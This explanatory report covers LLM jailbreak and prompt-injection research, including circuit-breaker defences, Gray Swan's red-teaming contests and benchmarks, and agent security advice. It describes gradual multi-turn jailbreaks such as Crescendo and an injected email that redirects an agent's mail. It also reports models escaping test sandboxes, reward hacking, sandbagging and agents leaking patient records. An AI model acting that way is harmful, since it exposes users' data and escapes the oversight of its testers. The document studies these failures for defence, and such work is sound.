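Attacks through an ordinary chat window are a bigger problem because anyone can try them. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024), most of them at the data company Scale AI, had experienced testers attack four defences built on Llama-3-8B. Up to three testers tried each of 240 harmful behaviours, and each had half an hour and no access to the model's internals. They could hold a conversation of any length, while the automated attacks in the comparison used a single prompt.

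The testers broke the circuit breaker model on 51.7% of the behaviours, compared with 8.3% for six automated attacks combined. A successful attack took them 14 minutes on average. The other defences did worse, with the testers succeeding on 70.4% of the behaviours against Cygnet and on 75.4% and 87.9% against two rival methods.

Cygnet's result is striking because every attack that used ordinary text had failed against it in the original tests. Li and colleagues warned against reading too much into such comparisons, since the testers' skill varied and Cygnet may have run with different background instructions in the two studies. The figures therefore don't establish that Cygnet is weaker than circuit breakers alone, but they do show that a score of zero against automated attacks is a poor guide to how a model will fare against a skilled person with half an hour to try.

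Some testers also complained that the models blocked too much. One found that the circuit breaker model reacted to particular words, so even a general question about what doctors do could end in gibberish once the reply mentioned disease. Another reported that Cygnet refused to discuss simple, harmless things. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that the rate of over-blocking in sensitive subjects such as medicine may be higher than the 6.2% measured on general requests.

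In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) looked inside the model to find out why attacks spread over a conversation succeed. They used Crescendo, which approaches a harmful answer gradually through questions that look innocent. An automated version succeeded in 54.2% of attempts on the circuit breaker version of Llama-3-8B, only slightly less often than on the original model. The AI judge that scored these attempts was not always reliable, so the team carried out five further attacks by hand and studied those closely.

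Researchers trained a classifier to distinguish harmful text from ordinary text using the model's representations. It was 99.9% accurate on single exchanges it had not seen before. They then gave the model the same harmful answer, preceded by varying amounts of the conversation that had led to it. The classifier labelled less of the answer harmful as they included more of the conversation. With the full conversation, the answer's representations were closer to those of ordinary text, so they did not trigger the circuit breaker. When the same answer followed a direct request, its representations moved back towards the harmful region.

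This contradicts the assumption that the representation of a harmful answer does not depend on how the attacker obtained it. Bullwinkel and colleagues got nearly identical results when they pasted the whole conversation into a single prompt, so the number of turns was not what mattered. The evidence is limited to five attacks on one small model, but the explanation fits what the human testers found. Developers could add gradual conversations to the circuit breaker set, but they would then have to anticipate attacks again, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

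### Where the method stands

Nasr and colleagues later built a stronger automated attack that did as well as human testers. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write jailbreaks. The model generated prompts, each prompt was scored, and training adjusted the model's weights to raise the scores. The attack broke circuit breakers on 100% of the HarmBench behaviours they tried. They deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, so the result shows that the defence can fail completely, but not how little computing power an attacker would need.

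Bullwinkel's account, in which the context changes how the model represents the answer, explains the failure better than the account from Nasr and colleagues. They blamed training against a fixed set of known attacks, which does not prepare a model for new ones. That description fits circuit breakers poorly, because they are trained on harmful answers rather than jailbreak prompts.

Circuit breakers have done better against attempts to unlock a hidden ability. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), the test models show an ability only when the user supplies a password, and the experimenters try to recover it without one. Their main technique, grafting, makes a fixed change to the model's internal state. It recovered 99% of the hidden ability from an ordinary locked model. After circuit breaker training, grafting recovered nothing and made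 the model slightly worse, and even fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. The paper describes the ability as "gated, not destroyed", and embedding attacks tailored to each input still break circuit breakers. On this evidence, the training makes a harmful answer harder to elicit, but the model can still produce one.

Gray Swan continues to develop Cygnet. On December 2, 2026, it added results for a Cygnet version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL to the indirect prompt injection benchmark on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The standard Nemotron was the easiest of 24 models to break in a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November, with attacks succeeding on 11.4% of attempts. Circuit breakers were designed in 2024 to stop content that a model should never produce. Prompt injection is a different problem, because a hidden instruction may ask an agent to do something that is often legitimate,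 such as sending an email.

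## How robust are today's models and agents, and what does he advise?

Prompt injection has become a large part of the work of Gray Swan, the company Fredrikson founded with Zico Kolter and Andy Zou. In a June 2026 interview, Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, he said that Gray Swan used to help AI developers mainly by testing whether chatbots followed their content rules. It now concentrates on agents, which browse the web, run code and use other software on someone's behalf. In 2023 he had worried that attackers would hijack such systems.

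### The Arena, Shade and Cygnal

Gray Swan does red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Its clients include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Much of the work happens on the Arena, an online platform where people compete for prize money by getting AI models to break their developers' rules. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, the company invited people in August 2024 to register for a jailbreaking championship with $40,000 in bounties. The Arena opened the next month.

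Most of the targets then were chatbots. Fredrikson described that first contest to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Contestants often jailbroke open models from Chinese developers within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever red teamers could usually jailbreak them within about a day. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne.

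Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on October 20, 2026, with a contest on indirect prompt injection and $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants attacked production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools in real products, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Since late 2025, Gray Swan had run a series of smaller injection contests with help from British and American government institutes. In those, contestants tried to make agents leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or move money.

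Attacking an agent takes more technical skill than arguing with a chatbot, because the attacker may have to plant text on a website or an image in a forum and get the agent to read it. The Arena's online community has stayed at about 15,000 people, but Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the best models. The new site has beginners' challenges and training certificates to attract more of them. A contest with fewer skilled attackers could produce a lower success rate even if the models had not improved.

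Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, is a family of models that the company trained for red teaming. Kolter told Latent Space that ordinary frontier models are bad at red teaming because they often refuse to do it, and that Shade is now better than people at breaking models. Fredrikson was more cautious, saying that Shade finds more breaks than people in a fixed time on a specific set of tasks, but has not reached "superhuman levels of red teaming". Even that narrower claim differs from the picture in 2025, when Nasr and colleagues wrote that expert humans routinely outperformed automated attacks. The founders also said they had run Shade on many recordings of people using OpenClaw, an agent that can operate a person's computer and accounts, and had found a way to break the agent in every one.

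Gray Swan's defensive product is Cygnal, a guardrail model that checks what passes between the user, the main model and its tools. The customer writes a policy in ordinary language, such as a rule that certain users may never access a certain database, and Cygnal looks for violations. Gray Swan trains Cygnal on attacks from its red teaming and claims that it has the highest block rate and lowest false positive rate on the market. In the interview, the founders called Cygnal quite good for coding agents with few plug-ins, but said it could not yet cover everything OpenClaw can do.

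### What the studies of agents found

In October 2024, Gray Swan announced AgentHarm, a benchmark that measures whether agents will carry out harmful tasks. Agents built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading models at the time, showed limited robustness even to basic jailbreaks. In CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, Fredrikson discussed a further finding that some models refuse a harmful request in text but comply once they have tools. So a developer can't assume that an agent is safe just because a chatbot built on the same model passed its tests.

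For *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), members of the public competed on the Arena to attack agents under realistic working conditions. In one successful attack, a user got a medical assistant, over several turns, to make an unauthorised tool call and disclose another patient's records. Looking up records is part of such an assistant's job, and doing so was wrong here only because the user had no right to see them. Refusal training aimed at obviously harmful content does little to prepare a model for such cases.

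Computer security poses the same difficulty. Defenders test their own networks with the techniques criminals use to break in, so a model that refuses all such requests is useless to them. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) proposes judging a refusal by its context. The framework includes a method for measuring missed and needless refusals, a list of environments where AI agents should never carry out cyber operations, and a benchmark. The benchmark measures how capable a model is at the task, how well its refusals withstand attack, and whether it notices the context. The paper also shows that restructuring a request can be enough to get around a refusal.

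In these cases the user was the attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which Fredrikson and Kolter co-wrote, studied attacks by a third party on agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer. Contestants had to make the agent do something harmful and keep the user from noticing. This is a stricter and more realistic test than causing harm alone, because a user who sees nothing wrong is likely to accept the result.

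The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts (about 3.2%) worked. The team released the contest environment but published only 95 of the successful attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen, an open model, and had failed to transfer to any closed one. That is more cautious than in 2023, when the GCG team published code that anyone could use to make new suffixes.

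Fredrikson described the Human Browser Agent Robustness Challenge, which was meant to test how a person would do in an AI agent's place. Gray Swan had either a gig worker or one of several AI agents carry out a set of browser tasks. The red teamers knew whether they were facing a person or an agent, so they used phishing against the people and prompt injection against the agents.

Humans came fourth in the ranking. Skilled attackers fooled them 60–70% of the time, though success varied widely with the attacker's skill at phishing. Some agents were very easy to hijack, while a couple were hijacked only a handful of times. Fredrikson said the best agents' results surprised him: "I didn't think we were there yet." But he did not conclude that these agents are safer than people. State-of-the-art models can still fall for an email that claims everything is a simulation and asks for all future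 mail to go to a stranger, which no person would fall for. Gig workers doing a set task may also be less careful than employees protecting their own accounts, so the human figure may not apply to office workers.

Artificial tests can also make models look worse. Fredrikson said that when the addresses or web pages in a test are obviously fake, models often treat the test as a simulation in which a harmful action doesn't matter.

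### Current scores, and what a low rate means

Gray Swan publishes its results on the Frontier Hazard Tracker. Two of its benchmarks test whether jailbreaks, over one or several turns, can get a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. A third measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task without an attacker's involvement. The table gives the scores of three models that Gray Swan added in mid-November 2026; lower is better.

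| Model | Chemical misuse, breaks per attempt | Biological misuse, breaks per attempt | Reward hacking, share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Separately, in the Arena's Hazard Hunt contest, which ran from November 16 to 27, red teamers broke the standard Nemotron on 11.4% of attempts. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest model to break, at 0.3%. The tracker also lists 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, without tying them to a named contest. Of the 4,508 red teamers in that tally, 1,179 broke at least one model.

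A rate of 0.3% sounds safe, but attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 0.003 probability of success, the chance of at least one success is about 45% after 200 attempts and 95% after 1,000. At Nemotron's rate, it reaches 95% after 25 attempts. An automated attacker can make a thousand attempts cheaply, and for some purposes, such as stealing a password, it needs to succeed only once.

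Real attempts are not independent, though, and the true figure can be higher or lower. Attackers learn from each refusal, which raises their chances, but they also repeat ideas that have already failed. Success rates can also differ widely between scenarios. Suppose 10% of attempts succeed in 3% of scenarios and none succeed in the rest. The overall rate is still 0.3%, but someone who makes 1,000 attempts at one randomly chosen scenario has only about a 3% chance of success. An attacker who could look for the weak scenarios would do far better. Outside a contest, a developer may also notice a thousand suspicious messages and block the account.

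The rate also depends on what the agent can do. The founders warned that the low published rates for Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model, came from a specific coding environment, and that rates would be much higher for an agent that operates a computer.

### His advice in 2026

Kolter argued in the interview that models do not become harder to attack just by getting larger, and that developers have made progress by training explicitly for robustness. Fredrikson supported this with a chart from the 2026 prompt injection paper. It compares each model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, with how often attacks on the model succeeded, and he saw essentially no correlation. The founders allowed that there might be a small correlation, but developers may also give more capable models more safety training, which would make the cause hard to identify. A comparison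 of 13 models is too small to rule out a modest effect of capability, but it is good evidence against waiting for larger models to solve the problem.

Fredrikson says that companies building agents can't rely on prompting alone. Customers often come to Gray Swan after a released product has gone wrong. For example, someone may have shown how to extract credentials from it, or the agent may have erased a database with no attacker involved. Many have tried rewriting the agent's instructions or reminding it repeatedly of its goal. He says this helps a little, but the model still has to do a difficult job while keeping track of a separate set of rules, and attackers succeed by confusing it about which rules apply. His customers are a biased sample, since a company that fixed its agent with a better prompt had no reason to call him. But his explanation of the failures is plausible for any agent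 that reads untrusted text.

Fredrikson would have a guardrail model judge the action an agent is about to take. Coding agents may work for hours and read many web pages, and a user may not want one to stop just because a page contained an injection that the agent ignored. "The real question is whether the agent's planned action violates a policy," he said. This approach makes false alarms less disruptive and can also catch harmful mistakes that no attacker caused. It works less well when the harm lies in the agent's answer, such as a product recommendation skewed by a hidden instruction, because the agent may never take a forbidden action.

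Guardrails can also fail, so Fredrikson wants limits on what a hijacked agent can reach. If a bank uses OpenClaw, he said, it should run the agent on a platform with its own security measures, where the agent can reach what it needs but not every customer's banking information. Kolter explained why using the programmer Simon Willison's idea of the "lethal trifecta". An agent is most dangerous when it reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can send data out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents this kind of data theft but makes the agent less useful. Many companies still give an agent all the permissions of the person it works for. Asking that person to approve each action is a weak substitute for limiting access, because people get used to clicking "yes".

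In the longer term, Fredrikson, who has a background in formal methods, hopes that AI agents will write formally verified code. Programmers can already write software with a machine-checked proof that it obeys a given policy, but he said this can take 10 or 20 times as long as writing the same program in Python, so few companies do it. If agents write the code, the extra labour matters much less, and people could still describe what they want in English. Verified code would remove many of the flaws that attackers exploit in ordinary software. It would not stop an injection from hijacking the agent, but it could make the access controls around the agent more reliable.

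In the summer of 2026, AI models under test got out of their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. Fredrikson told CyberScoop that this happened during tests of hacking ability with the guardrails off, not during safety testing. OpenAI (2026) gave a similar account of incidents at two outside testers, saying that some cyber evaluations deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. So the escapes are poor evidence of how the released versions behave, but they show that testers need stronger containment. Fredrikson told Kahn that Gray Swan attacks its own test environments, brings in third parties to do the same, and monitors agents for signs of escape. On the public Arena, it offers only models with their guardrails on. Some private contests, limited to participants it has vetted, use models without guardrails.

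### Outside testing and conflicts of interest

The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for the industry, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that an outside tester can confirm a developer's safety claims, bring different methods and supply expertise the developer lacks. Gray Swan's work on Claude Mythos Preview is an example. Anthropic wanted to know how well the model would keep to its task when a coding agent read untrusted text, and Shade attacked it with up to 200 attempts to refine each attack.

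Mythos Preview also had the lowest attack success rates on a Gray Swan benchmark of 19 injection scenarios. According to public notes on the evaluation, titled *Gray Swan*, Gray Swan and Anthropic found and corrected errors in the benchmark's grading before publication. Fixing errors is good practice, and a developer who knows its model well may be the first to spot them, but Anthropic therefore helped revise the grading of a test on which its own model came first.

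Testing from outside has limits even when the tester is impartial. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, while many risks depend on how a developer uses and controls its models internally. It recommends giving evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Red teaming like Gray Swan's can show that a model is easy to hijack, but not whether its developer monitors the agents it runs in-house.

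Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about the field's independence. Gray Swan raises the same question because it ranks models from companies that pay it for testing and sponsor its contests. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", the document that describes a new model to the public. Kolter sits on OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee, and an OpenAI model came first in Hazard Hunt. There is no evidence that these ties affected the ranking, but readers have reason to want it checked.

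Gray Swan's wish to keep its laboratory clients could make it too lenient, but selling Cygnal also gives it a reason to make unprotected models look dangerous. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, illustrates the pressure to be lenient with an imaginary evaluator who fears that a critical report will lose him future work. Bak-Coleman is criticizing a set of rules from the AI Evaluator Forum, not Gray Swan, but any tester who depends on repeat invitations faces the same incentive. Anthropic's standard, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Gray Swan meets the financial part depends on how much of its income comes from each laboratory.

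Gray Swan's reply is an independence policy, published with the tracker's methodology. The company also says its own researchers write the benchmarks, run each new release on them and publish every result, which would prevent it from leaving out a client's bad score. Contestants on the Arena attack the models without knowing which is which, so they can't favour a sponsor. Gray Swan invites readers to report errors, but outsiders can't rerun the tests to check the scores, because the company withholds the benchmark questions to keep them out of training data.
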